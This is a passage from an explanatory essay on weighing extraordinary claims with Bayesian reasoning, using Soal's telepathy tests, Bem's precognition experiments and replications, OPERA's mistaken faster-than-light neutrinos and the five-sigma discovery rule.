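| Deception | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 99.99999% |

The data support every hypothesis that predicts them. Telepathy becomes 1,000 times as probable as before, but so does deception, which therefore remains 10 million times as probable as telepathy. At Mrs Stewart's hit rate, about 800 guesses would make deception as probable as chance, and about 1,600 would make it 1,000 times as probable as chance. The other 35,000 guesses do not change the odds between deception and telepathy, just as adding witnesses cannot rule out an error they all share.

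A cheat could have produced any score, so cheating gives no particular reason to expect 25.36%. The same objection applies to telepathy, because nobody knew beforehand how strong it would be.

Jaynes concludes that this kind of experiment can never convince him, and denies that this makes him dogmatic. Parapsychologists would first have to bring the total probability of deception below that of telepathy, which for him means below one in 10 billion. No laboratory could earn that much trust from its record alone. But he gives two cases in which doubters were convinced. Educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed meteorites as folklore, until stones fell at Laigle in 1803 and French scientists could study the fragments. Jaynes's own group once claimed that its method of analysing signals was orders of magnitude better than the usual one, and other scientists at first suspected that its members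 were charlatans. The group then gave away its programs so that doubters could try them on data they chose themselves. In both cases the new evidence was hard to explain by deception.

Jaynes also cites books by Hansel (1980) and Kurtz (1985) that support evidence of deception in Soal's work. In 1978 Betty Markwick examined Soal's tests of another subject, Basil Shackleton. She found that parts of the target lists repeated earlier parts with extra digits inserted, and that most of the extra digits coincided with hits. This is what one would expect if somebody had altered the lists to create hits, and it is very hard to explain otherwise.

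### One report that drives two people apart

Suppose that a believer gives telepathy a probability of 10%, deception 1% and chance 89%, while a sceptic has the priors in the table. Before the experiment, both consider chance by far the most probable explanation of Mrs Stewart's results. They then read the same report and agree on how probable the report is under each explanation. The believer's probability for telepathy rises to 91%, with deception at 9%. The sceptic's probability for telepathy rises to one in 10 million, and she becomes almost certain of deception.

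*Converging and diverging views* (2009), a blog post, quotes at length Jaynes's explanation of such cases. Jaynes argues that people who read about an experiment learn only that somebody claims to have obtained the result. If they think deception more probable than the result, he says, the claim has "the opposite effect" from the one intended. A commenter objects that people are always at least slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true, so making it can never count as evidence against it.

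In the example the comment is right, because even the sceptic's credence in telepathy went up. But the rule has exceptions. Suppose the sceptic thinks that real telepathy would be faint, so that it would lead to a report of near-perfect scores in only one case in 10,000, and that without telepathy, cheats and careless experimenters would lead to such a report in one case in 1,000. Near-perfect scores should then make her think telepathy about ten times less probable. Someone who trusts the laboratory and expects telepaths to score that well should think it more probable, and both would be reasoning correctly.

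Jaynes thought that scientists escape this problem because they rightly trust each other. He wrote that hundreds of new experiments appear every month and only about one a decade turns out to have been wrong. *Ed Jaynes outta control* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls his belief disturbing. Psychologists soon had a prominent case against his view.

### Bem's nine experiments

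Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, published evidence for precognition in a leading journal of social psychology. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) describes nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Most of them test a familiar effect in reverse order. People recall words better after rehearsing them, for example, so Bem gave participants a recall test first and had them rehearse some of the words afterwards.

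In the first experiment, 100 students each made 36 guesses. Two curtains appeared on a computer screen, and the student clicked on the one that seemed to hide a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the click. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1% of the time, or 828 times in 1,560, compared with the 780 expected by chance. Chance would produce a result that good about once in 100 experiments. With all other pictures they were right 49.8% of the time.

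Psychologists often measure an effect by d, the average departure from chance divided by the standard deviation between people. In the first experiment d was 0.25, and it averaged 0.22 across all nine experiments. Bem counted eight of the nine as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than one time in 20.

Bem cites the maxim himself. He accepts that the lack of any theory of precognition is a good reason to ask for extraordinary evidence, but not to reject all evidence in advance. He also mentions a survey of 1,100 American college professors in which 34% of the psychologists declared such phenomena impossible, compared with 2% of the other professors. If those psychologists meant it literally, they assigned the phenomena a prior probability of zero, which violates Cromwell's rule.

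### Odds at the casino

Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), four psychologists in Amsterdam, answered Bem in the same journal with *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. They give precognition the prior of one in 10²⁰ mentioned earlier, but only as an illustration. They argue that nobody knows of an organ or process that could sense the future, and that natural selection should have filled the world with powerful psychics if precognition were possible.

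Their best argument is about roulette. A gambler who could foresee the right colour 53.1% of the time, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million before going broke. The house breaks even against someone who is right 51.4% of the time. Even weaker psychics could win by betting on their majority vote, since 1,000 people who were each right 51% of the time would produce a correct majority about 73% of the time. Yet casinos make profits, so the ability either works on erotic pictures but not on roulette, or is too small to beat the house, if it exists at all.

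A flawless experiment whose data were 19 times as probable with precognition as without it would raise a prior of one in 10²⁰ to 19 in 10²⁰. Wagenmakers and colleagues present this as a case of the maxim, which they credit to Laplace. But they also analyzed Bem's data using Bayes factors, which don't depend on the prior for precognition, and concluded that even by this measure the data gave little support.

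### Two sets of Bayes factors

Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011), in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, reanalysed the same nine experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. The p-value in the table is the probability, if there is no effect, of a result at least as far from chance in either direction as the one observed. A Bayes factor above 1 favours precognition, and a factor below 1 favours chance.

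| Experiment | p-value | Bayes factor, Wagenmakers and colleagues | Bayes factor, Bem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine | | 0.63 | 13,669 |

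The two sides agree about the data but differ about how large the effect would be if precognition existed. The hypothesis that precognition exists covers many possible effect sizes (d), so the Bayes factor depends on how much weight each one gets. Wagenmakers and colleagues used a standard set of weights that puts 57% on effects of 0.8 or more, and 6% on effects above 10. Bem and colleagues put 90% of the weight on effects of at most 0.5, because effects in psychology are typically between 0.2 and 0.3.

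A simpler set of weights shows why this matters. In the first experiment, d was 0.25. If every effect from zero up to some maximum gets equal weight, the Bayes factor is about 11 with a maximum of 0.5, about 3 with a maximum of 2, and about 0.6 with a maximum of 10, which favours chance. An effect of 5 would have made nearly every guess correct, which did not happen, so putting weight on effects that large lowers the Bayes factor. No choice of weights could raise it above about 22, the value when all the weight is on an effect of exactly 0.25, chosen after seeing the result.

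For most of the experiments, the two sides' Bayes factors differ by a factor of about three. Bem and colleagues multiplied the nine experiments' Bayes factors together, and nine such disagreements in the same direction multiply to a factor of more than 20,000.

Bem and colleagues seem to be right about the size of the effect. Nobody would need experiments to detect an effect of 0.8, and the roulette argument itself implies that any real effect must be small. Wagenmakers and colleagues had checked their result against other weights, but Bem and colleagues point out that these were all spread widely too. A curve from the same family with 90% of its weight below 0.5 gives a combined Bayes factor of 1,964. Wagenmakers and colleagues replied in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* that their arguments still held. *Bayesian statistics*, a chapter of an online textbook,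 uses the exchange to warn that a Bayes factor only compares two particular hypotheses, and changes when one of them does.

Neither result would convince someone with a very low prior. A factor of 13,669 would raise a prior of one in 10²⁰ to only about one in 7 × 10¹⁵. Bem and colleagues calculate that a sceptic who counts only effects in the predicted direction would need a prior of one in 100 million or lower to stay about 95% sure that there was no effect. They consider this very strong scepticism, but Jaynes's prior for telepathy was a hundred times lower than one in 100 million.

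### The rival that both analyses left out

Both sets of Bayes factors compare precognition with pure chance, just as Jaynes's first calculation for Mrs Stewart compared telepathy with chance. Neither set includes the possibility that the way Bem chose and analysed his data would produce positive results even if there were no precognition. That possibility has a prior probability far higher than one in 10²⁰.

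Wagenmakers and colleagues did raise this possibility, separately from their Bayes factors. The first experiment used several kinds of picture, and only the erotic ones gave a result. If participants had done well on the positive pictures, or badly on the negative ones, Bem might have explained the results differently. In the fifth experiment he tested men and women separately, although he had said that earlier work showed no systematic difference between the sexes. In the third he reported only transformed reaction times, and Wagenmakers and colleagues wondered how the untransformed ones had come out. They also quote his advice to psychologists who leave data collection to their students: examine the data from every angle and "go on a fishing expedition for something—anything—interesting". They accept this as a way of finding hypotheses, provided the researcher then tests them on new data.

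If a researcher tests five kinds of picture and would report a success with any of them at the one-in-20 level, chance alone produces at least one success 23% of the time. That is not enough to explain Bem's results, because at that rate eight or more of nine experiments would succeed only about once in 20,000 tries. If flexible analysis raised the rate to 60%, eight or more would succeed 7% of the time. Bem and colleagues also object that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set, a fact Wagenmakers and colleagues had not mentioned. A researcher running a replication has less freedom to choose the hypothesis, but may still have some freedom in the analysis.

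Leaving studies unpublished can also make an effect appear where there is none. Bem cites a review of 309 precognition experiments from 1935 to 1977, whose results lay on average 0.69 standard deviations above chance. The reviewers calculated that it would take 46 unreported studies for every reported one to cancel this. But they assumed that the unreported studies averaged exactly at chance, which is unlikely if researchers leave their failures unpublished. If there were no effect and researchers published only the studies that came out above chance, the published half would average 0.80 standard deviations above it, and one unreported study for each reported one would be enough to cancel the result.

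Bem anticipated this reasoning. He wrote that someone with a low prior might sensibly suspect "some unknown flaw or artifact" in an unfamiliar statistical analysis before believing in precognition, and he gave this as his reason for using simple tests. The same suspicion applies to a researcher's choice of simple tests.

### The replications

Other psychologists repeated the experiments. In *Failing the Future* (2012), Ritchie, Wiseman and French describe three attempts to reproduce the effect of later rehearsal on recall. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting data. Across the 150 participants, chance alone would have produced a result at least as favourable to the effect 83% of the time. Jeff Galak and colleagues, also in 2012, repeated the recall experiments with 3,289 participants and found no effect either. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, a record of replications,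 includes a failed 2021 replication of another of Bem's effects.

*Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. According to an online summary, *Feeling the Future*, the average effect was 0.09, with a Bayes factor of 5.1 billion. Among independent replications, the average effect was 0.06, about a quarter of what Bem first found, and the Bayes factor was 3,853. Seven of eight statistical checks showed no sign that selective reporting had compromised the result.

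The factor of five billion has the same weakness as Mrs Stewart's. If a shared bias pushes many of the 90 experiments towards positive results, adding more such experiments makes chance a less credible explanation but doesn't make precognition more credible relative to bias. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, say that combined analyses in this field currently have low credibility because many of the underlying studies were exploratory and the combining can itself be biased.

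An experiment can distinguish precognition from bias only if it leaves little room for bias. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test, the Transparent Psi Project, in which ten laboratories repeated Bem's first experiment. A panel of 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it agreed on the design before anyone collected data. Each guess went straight to a public archive that recorded every change, so nobody could drop or alter data unnoticed. The experimenters had to film a trial session to show that they followed the script, and outside auditors checked the software and the data.

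The 2,115 participants made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and were right 49.89% of the time. Kekecs and colleagues had decided in advance to claim support for either side only if four tests agreed. Three of the tests were Bayes factors that gave different weights to the possible effect sizes, including the weights that Bem, Utts and Johnson had proposed and a set based on Bem's original result. All three favoured chance by more than 25 to 1. The reported totals imply a factor of roughly 70 in favour of chance with Bem, Utts and Johnson's weights, and roughly 200 with equal weights. The conclusion no longer depended on the choice of effect sizes, as it had in 2011.

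The project had a better than 95% chance of detecting a true hit rate of 51%. But if the true rate were 50.2%, its results would have supported chance more than half the time, so it could have missed a very small effect. Some parapsychologists might also say that sceptical experimenters suppress the ability, and most of the laboratory leaders had little belief in the paranormal. But one leader, Patrizio Tressoldi, a co-author of the 2016 analysis, scored 23 out of 36 on a scale of such belief, and his laboratory tested 291 people. Adding his data to the others' did not change the result.

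Walleczek and colleagues then used the same procedures in three further studies with 26,483 participants. The first found no precognition, but participants guessed right slightly less often than chance predicts, 49.48% of the time. The second, with 127,000 guesses, tested for this below-chance guessing and confirmed it, with a rate of 49.65%. That is 2.5 standard errors below chance, almost exactly as far as Bem's first result was above it. In the third, with 217,800 guesses, the rate was 50.07% and the effect disappeared. Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive is the more plausible explanation, partly because the result did not repeat and partly because no accepted theory predicts it. Their second study shows that even a preregistered confirmation can mislead, so a single confirmation is modest evidence when the prior is low.

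### What a low prior does not reveal

Sceptics who gave precognition a tiny prior probability were right to doubt Bem's conclusion. A tiny prior implies that some rival explanation is probably true, but not which one or how many other findings it affects. Wagenmakers and colleagues recognised this when they argued that Bem's paper should change psychologists' beliefs about their methods, not about precognition.

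Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) attributes Bem's results to questionable research practices. A note added in 2023 treats the Transparent Psi Project as indirect confirmation. The project makes bias the most likely explanation, since pure chance would hardly have produced eight successes in nine experiments. But the project can't show which practices were responsible, and Kekecs and colleagues say that no single replication can settle what happened in a whole literature. They use "pure bias theory" for the view that flexible analysis, selective publication and careless methods can produce a field full of positive findings without any real effect.

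If that view is correct, the same practices can produce equally strong apparent evidence for ordinary hypotheses. If Bem had used his methods to report an effect that seemed to have a 50% chance of being real, a reader who accepted the combined Bayes factor of 13,669 would have become 99.99% sure of the effect and had little reason to look for a flaw.

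## The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 a team of physicists reported that neutrinos travel faster than light, a claim as hard to believe as Bem's. Five months later they announced two possible faults in their equipment, which turned out to explain the result, whereas nobody knows exactly what went wrong in Bem's experiments.

Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass that pass through rock nearly undisturbed. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of them through the Earth's crust to a detector called OPERA, 730 km away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Physicists had built OPERA to detect one type of neutrino turning into another, but they could also use it to measure how fast neutrinos travel.

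### Timing a neutrino

*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team timed the neutrinos. At CERN, protons struck a graphite target in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds and produced particles that decayed into neutrinos. Any proton in a burst could have led to the neutrino that OPERA detected, so the team could not time neutrinos individually. Instead, they recorded how the number of protons varied during each burst and compared this pattern with the arrival times of more than 15,000 neutrinos. They took the time of flight to be the delay that made the two patterns match best.

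Light would need about 2.44 milliseconds for the journey. To detect a difference of a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the team needed synchronised clocks in two countries. They installed atomic clocks and matching GPS receivers at both ends, and metrology institutes in Switzerland and Germany checked the timing link. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm. The position measurements were precise enough to show a 7 cm shift at Gran Sasso after the April 2009 earthquake.

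The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, which would put them about 18 metres ahead of a light beam, at a speed 25 parts in a million above the speed of light. Physics Today's *National newspapers react to claim that neutrinos move faster than light* (2011) quotes the end of the team's first paper, where the team promises further work on "possible still unknown systematic effects" and deliberately offers no theoretical interpretation. It also quotes the *New York Times* version of the maxim, "Incredible claims require incredible evidence." In CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the team's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, said months of checks had found no instrumental effect that could explain the result, and that the team looked forward to independent measurements.

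### Why physicists doubted the result

According to relativity, a particle with mass can approach the speed of light but cannot reach it. At OPERA's energies, a neutrino should be slower than light by less than one part in 10¹⁹, a difference far too small to measure. Physicists had looked for departures from relativity for decades and had found none.

Physicists had also timed neutrinos over a much longer distance in 1987, when detectors on Earth picked up neutrinos from a supernova, an exploding star, at about the time its light arrived. The star was roughly 160,000 light years away, so neutrinos travelling at the speed OPERA reported would have arrived about four years before the light. The 1987 arrival times limit any difference between the speeds of neutrinos and light to about two parts in a billion, less than a ten-thousandth of the difference OPERA reported.

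The supernova neutrinos had over a thousand times less energy than OPERA's, so neutrinos might exceed the speed of light only at high energies. But the OPERA team found no sign that speed depended on energy within their own beam. Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, added that the three types of neutrino are known to travel at almost exactly the same speed, so if one type were faster than light, all three would have to be.

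Their main argument was about energy. A charged particle that moves through water faster than light does in water gives off light and slows down. Cohen and Glashow calculated that a neutrino moving faster than light in empty space would similarly lose energy by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons, about three quarters of its energy each time. After 730 km, hardly any neutrinos would have more than 12.5 GeV (billion electronvolts, a unit of energy) left. The beam's average energy was about 17 GeV, and OPERA had detected many neutrinos with far more than 12.5. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2011), in *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos*, looked for these pairs with ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, and found none.

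Cohen and Glashow's conclusion that they had refuted the faster-than-light interpretation was slightly too strong, because their calculation depends on how neutrinos exceed the speed of light. *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) describes a model in which neutrinos would not suffer the energy loss they calculated. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) goes further, arguing that theory can rule out a model but that only a failed repetition can disprove an experiment. This is wrong if "disprove" means making the reported effect improbable. Most ways for neutrinos to outrun light would have left signs that nobody saw, which lowers the probability that the neutrinos did so.

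One earlier result, however, gave OPERA some support. In 2007 the American experiment MINOS had measured neutrinos travelling 51 parts in a million faster than light, with an error of 29. If its errors follow the usual bell curve, that measurement is about three times as probable if OPERA's speed is right as if neutrinos travel at the speed of light. This is about 1.6 bits of evidence, too little to give anyone who doubted OPERA because of relativity a reason to change their mind.

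### What six sigma measured

Science in the net's *Neutrino OPERA experiments* reports that the neutrinos' early arrival had a significance of 6.0 sigma, meaning it was six standard deviations from the arrival time expected at the speed of light. Particle physicists usually require five sigma for a discovery. If neutrinos travelled at the speed of light and the team had estimated its errors correctly, random error would produce an arrival this early about once in a billion experiments.

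The calculation combines two kinds of error. Statistical error comes from the limited number of neutrinos, and four times as many would halve it. Systematic error comes from the apparatus and the analysis, and affects every neutrino in much the same way. If the team has the delay in a cable wrong by 5 nanoseconds, the result will still be wrong by 5 nanoseconds after a million neutrinos. OPERA's statistical error was 6.9 nanoseconds and its systematic error was 7.4. Their squares add up to 102, whose square root is 10.1, and 60.7 divided by 10.1 is 6.0.

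The team could calculate the statistical error from the data. To get the systematic error, they had to list everything that might shift the timing and estimate how uncertain each item was. The six-sigma result therefore depended on the list being complete and the estimates correct, because the calculation made no allowance for faults that nobody had thought of.

Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, finds the maxim sensible and suggests that physicists should ask for stronger evidence when a result is more surprising. For faster-than-light neutrinos, he suggests more than eight sigma. But OPERA could have met this standard by collecting enough data. With unlimited neutrinos the statistical error would vanish, leaving the systematic error of 7.4 nanoseconds, and the measured early arrival of 60.7 nanoseconds is 8.2 times that. Since the cause was a timing fault, the extra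 neutrinos would have appeared just as early, and the team would have become more confident in a false result.

Lyons seems more useful on systematic errors, which he considers harder to estimate than statistical ones. He reports the physicist Bob Cousins's recommendation to ask how much larger the systematic error would have to be to bring a result down to five sigma, and whether an error that large is plausible. For OPERA, the systematic error would have to be 10 nanoseconds instead of the team's estimate of 7.4. If it were twice the estimate, the result would fall to 3.7 sigma.

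### An illustrative sum

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of neutrinos travelling this much faster than light is one in a million. If random error is the only rival explanation, a six-sigma result is up to 66 million times more likely if they do than if they don't. The posterior odds would then be up to 66 to 1 in favour, so physicists should have believed the result.

Now suppose there is one chance in 100 that an undetected timing fault made the neutrinos look about 60 nanoseconds early. The probability of the result if neutrinos do not exceed the speed of light is then about one in 100 instead of one in 66 million, so the likelihood ratio is about 100. A shared error limits the evidence from a group of witnesses in the same way. The probability that neutrinos travel faster than light rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000, and the explanation is almost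 certainly a timing fault.

The figure of one in 100 is invented but not unreasonably high. The corrected version of the OPERA paper lists twelve sources of systematic error for the main analysis. If each had one chance in 1,000 of containing a large fault, the chance of at least one would be about 1.2%. The true figure might be lower, because a fault need not have produced an error of this size and direction. If it were one in 1,000, the posterior would also be about one in 1,000. For the claim to be more probable than not, the team would have needed to be sure that the chance of such a fault was below one in a million.

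In October and November 2011 the team repeated the measurement with a beam of pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, sent 524 nanoseconds apart by CERN, so that they could match each neutrino to its pulse. The 20 neutrinos they used were again about 60 nanoseconds early. This showed that the matching of patterns had not caused the anomaly, but the new run relied on the same clocks, cables and detector as before. If the matching had accounted for half of the one-in-100 chance of a fault, ruling it out would have raised the probability of the claim only from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000.

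### The loose fibre and the fast clock

In December 2011, after that year's run ended, the team began to remeasure the timing equipment at Gran Sasso. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the GPS time signal from the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. The team had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and 2007, and put the uncertainty at one nanosecond. The delay was now 73 nanoseconds longer.

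By February 2012 the OPERA team had traced the difference to a badly connected optical fibre. Less light was reaching the receiver in the master clock, so the electrical signal rose more slowly and took longer to cross the threshold for registering a pulse. This made OPERA's clock about 73 nanoseconds late, so it recorded the neutrinos as arriving too early. When technicians reconnected the fibre, the delay returned to its 2006 value.

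The other fault had the opposite effect, making neutrinos seem to arrive later than they did. Between signals from the surface, the master clock kept time on its own for 0.6 seconds and ran fast by 0.124 parts in a million, so its error grew to as much as 74 nanoseconds before the next reset. Correcting both faults reduced the early arrival from 57.8 nanoseconds, the figure in a revised analysis of November 2011, to 6.5. The fast clock had therefore probably offset, on average, about 20 of the 73 nanoseconds caused by the first fault.

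The team still had to show that the fibre had been loose while they were collecting their data, and not just in December. They did this using muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Some muons travel almost horizontally through a thinner part of the mountain and cross both OPERA and another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. If OPERA's clock had slipped, the recorded time between the two detectors would have changed. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) found in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* that this time changed abruptly by 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and changed back in December 2011, so the fault covered all the data from 2009 to 2011. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) reports 306 muons. The muons' timing did not depend on the distance to CERN, the GPS link or the speed of neutrinos.

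ICARUS had meanwhile timed neutrinos from the short pulses of 2011. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports that, on average, they arrived within a nanosecond of when light would have. CERN then provided another two weeks of short pulses in May 2012, and four Gran Sasso experiments, Borexino, ICARUS, LVD and OPERA, all measured speeds consistent with that of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) gives OPERA's result from the 2012 data.

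| Measurement | Neutrinos | Early arrival (ns) | Statistical error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA, first report | over 15,000 | 60.7 | ±6.9 | ±7.4 |
| ICARUS, short pulses of 2011 | 7 | 0.3 | ±4.9 | ±9.0 |
| OPERA, corrected | 15,223 | 6.5 | ±7.4 | +8.3, −8.0 |
| OPERA, short pulses of 2012 | 104 recorded | 0.6 | ±0.4 | ±3.0 |

The seven ICARUS neutrinos were stronger evidence against the claim than OPERA's 15,000 had been for it, because their timing didn't depend on the loose connection. ICARUS used the same GPS link to CERN as OPERA and relied on the survey of OPERA's position, but it had its own detector, electronics and fibre delay. The shared parts helped to locate the error, because a fault in the GPS link or the survey would have made the ICARUS neutrinos seem early too.

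### Doubting the result and examining it

Most physicists did not believe that the neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and they were right. When the final measurements came in, CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said "it is what we all expected deep down." The physicists' doubt rested on evidence from supernova neutrinos, the energies of the neutrinos in the beam and a century of tests of relativity, whereas a single overlooked fault in a long chain of clocks and cables would explain the result.

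The OPERA team could have applied the maxim better to their own equipment. They relied on a fibre delay measured in 2006 and 2007, and their account mentions no new measurement of it until December 2011, after they had announced the anomaly and found it again in a second run. If a fault is by far the most probable explanation, the best use of effort is to remeasure every link in the measurement chain, which a second run through the same chain does not do. But this is easy to say now that we know which link was loose. The team had already checked the GPS link and the survey with outside experts, and they published partly to get help finding what they had missed.

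People who dismissed the result without examining it would also have been right about neutrinos, but a low prior could not show them where the fault was, any more than it could with Bem's experiments. Physicists who broke Cromwell's rule by giving the claim a probability of zero would have had no reason to ask ICARUS for a measurement, and would have gone on ignoring the anomaly if it had been real. Even at one chance in 10,000, a discovery that overturned relativity was probably worth a few weeks of beam time. If three laboratories with separate beams, clocks and surveys had each found the same early arrival, and each had one chance in 100 of a fault that produced it, their results would have raised a prior of one in a million to even odds.

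The examination also improved the experiment. For the May 2012 run, CERN installed a system to monitor the fibre delay and the master clock's frequency, and OPERA's systematic error fell from about 8 nanoseconds to 3.

The team found the fast clock only because the loose fibre had made them suspicious. If the fibre had been sound, the clock alone would have made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 15 nanoseconds later than light, a difference of 1.5 sigma. Physicists would probably have called that agreement with relativity, and nobody would have looked for a fault.

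## The Higgs boson and the five-sigma rule

Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only when a result lies at least five sigma from what they would expect if nothing new were there. If the errors follow the bell curve, chance alone produces an excess that large about once in 3.5 million experiments. According to Lyons, journals are very reluctant to allow the word "discovery" in a paper whose result is below five sigma. A result can pass this threshold and still be wrong, as OPERA's mistaken measurement of faster-than-light neutrinos did at six sigma.

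On 4 July 2012 two teams at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle that they suspected was the Higgs boson. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, needs the Higgs boson, and physicists had long been looking for it. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) reports that ATLAS reached five sigma by combining the two kinds of decay that reveal the particle best. CMS reached five sigma with a similar combination, and 4.9 sigma when it added other kinds of decay, as planned.

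### Where the rule came from

In the 1960s physicists looked for new particles by sorting collisions into histograms and searching for bumps. They made so many histograms, each with many bins, that bumps could easily appear by chance. Other experiments often failed to find the reported particles. At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez's group began comparing its bumps with simulated data that contained no particle. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated how often chance would produce a bump, and advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects". He thought experimenters who had spent a year and perhaps a million dollars could publish a smaller bump, but should realise that it called only for a repeat of the experiment.

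Suppose a physicist looks for a bump in 1,000 separate places. Chance produces a three-sigma bump in any one place about once in 740 tries, so the probability of at least one such bump is 74%. The probability of at least one five-sigma bump is only about one in 3,500. Physicists call the increased chance of a false alarm from searching many places the look-elsewhere effect. It mattered for the Higgs boson because the Standard Model did not fix the particle's mass. ATLAS and CMS therefore calculated the probability that chance alone would produce a bump anywhere in a range of masses, as well as at the mass where they found one. They did this for two ranges because the choice of range is arbitrary.

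Lyons gives three other reasons for the rule. Many effects of three or four sigma have disappeared when physicists collected more data, although he thinks someone should check whether five-sigma claims have failed less often than four-sigma ones. The rule also gives some protection when a team has underestimated its systematic errors. If systematic errors dominate the uncertainty in a five-sigma result and are really twice the estimate, the result is only 2.5 sigma, which chance would produce about 20,000 times as often as a five-sigma one.

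Lyons's last reason is a "subconscious Bayes factor". Even physicists who never calculate a prior would demand extremely strong evidence that energy is not conserved, because they find the claim so improbable beforehand. The name is misleading, since Lyons is describing the prior odds, not the Bayes factor.

### Different thresholds for different claims

These considerations vary from one search to another, so Lyons also uses them to argue against a single threshold. He proposes different thresholds for different claims, intending them to provoke discussion rather than serve as fixed rules. The table gives some of his suggested thresholds.

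| Claim | Surprising? | Places to look | Systematic error a concern? | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | One | No | 3 |
| A mismatch in the muon's magnetism | Yes | One | Yes | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | A range of masses | Medium | 5 |
| Gravitational waves | No | Enormously many | Yes | 7 |
| Supersymmetric partners of known particles | Yes | Very many | Yes | 7 |
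| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormously | One | Yes | More than 8 |

Physicists had already found top quarks in pairs, and the Standard Model predicted that collisions would sometimes produce them singly. It would have been surprising not to find any produced singly, so Lyons thinks three sigma should have been enough to claim a discovery. Gravitational waves would not have been surprising either, but he asks for seven sigma for them, presumably because a signal could come at any time, at many frequencies and in many forms.

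Cousins agrees that a fixed threshold conflicts with the maxim, which he calls one of the most commonly stated tenets of science, but he doubts that experienced physicists really follow the five-sigma rule automatically. For the Higgs boson, though, he thinks a high threshold was partly justified because the search was famous and a false claim would have been embarrassing. This consideration is separate from the prior, because Bayes's rule determines how probable the particle is, while deciding when to announce it also depends on the harm done by being wrong.

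### How much evidence five sigma is

The one-in-3.5-million figure is a p-value, not the probability that nothing new is there. To measure the strength of the evidence from a sigma value, we need to know how probable the result would be under some other hypothesis.

The height of a bell curve z standard deviations from its centre is exp(−z²/2) times its height at the centre. The hypothesis most favourable to a discovery predicts exactly the value the physicists found, so the result lies at the centre of that hypothesis's curve. Under the hypothesis of nothing new, the same result lies five standard deviations from the centre. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most exp(12.5), about 268,000, or 18 bits.

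Physicists can seldom predict an effect that precisely, so the real Bayes factor is usually lower. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, recommend a bound that depends only on the p-value, p:

largest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p),

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. Under reasonable assumptions, no way of spreading weight over the possible effects can give a larger one. For the one-in-20 level that many psychologists use, the bound is only about 2.5.

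| Sigma | Chance if nothing is there | Largest possible likelihood ratio | Bound from the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 90 | 41 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 268,000 | 85,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 79 trillion | 17 trillion |

The difference between 4.9 and 5 sigma is trivial on this scale. At 4.9 sigma the largest likelihood ratio is 164,000, which is 0.7 bits less evidence than at 5 sigma.

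The look-elsewhere effect also lowers the Bayes factor. If a particle could have any of 1,000 masses, all equally probable, a five-sigma bump at one of them favours the hypothesis that a particle exists at some mass by a factor of at most about 268. A factor of 268 would still make someone who had given the Higgs boson even odds 99.6% sure of it. A second experiment that finds a bump at the same mass needs no such correction, because the first result already specifies which mass to test. CMS and ATLAS also used different detectors and independent data, so a fault in one detector could not have produced both results.

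Ruling out "nothing new" did not establish what the new particle was. The teams at first announced a "new boson". In spring 2013, after they had analysed more data, it seemed clear to both that the particle was a Higgs boson.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

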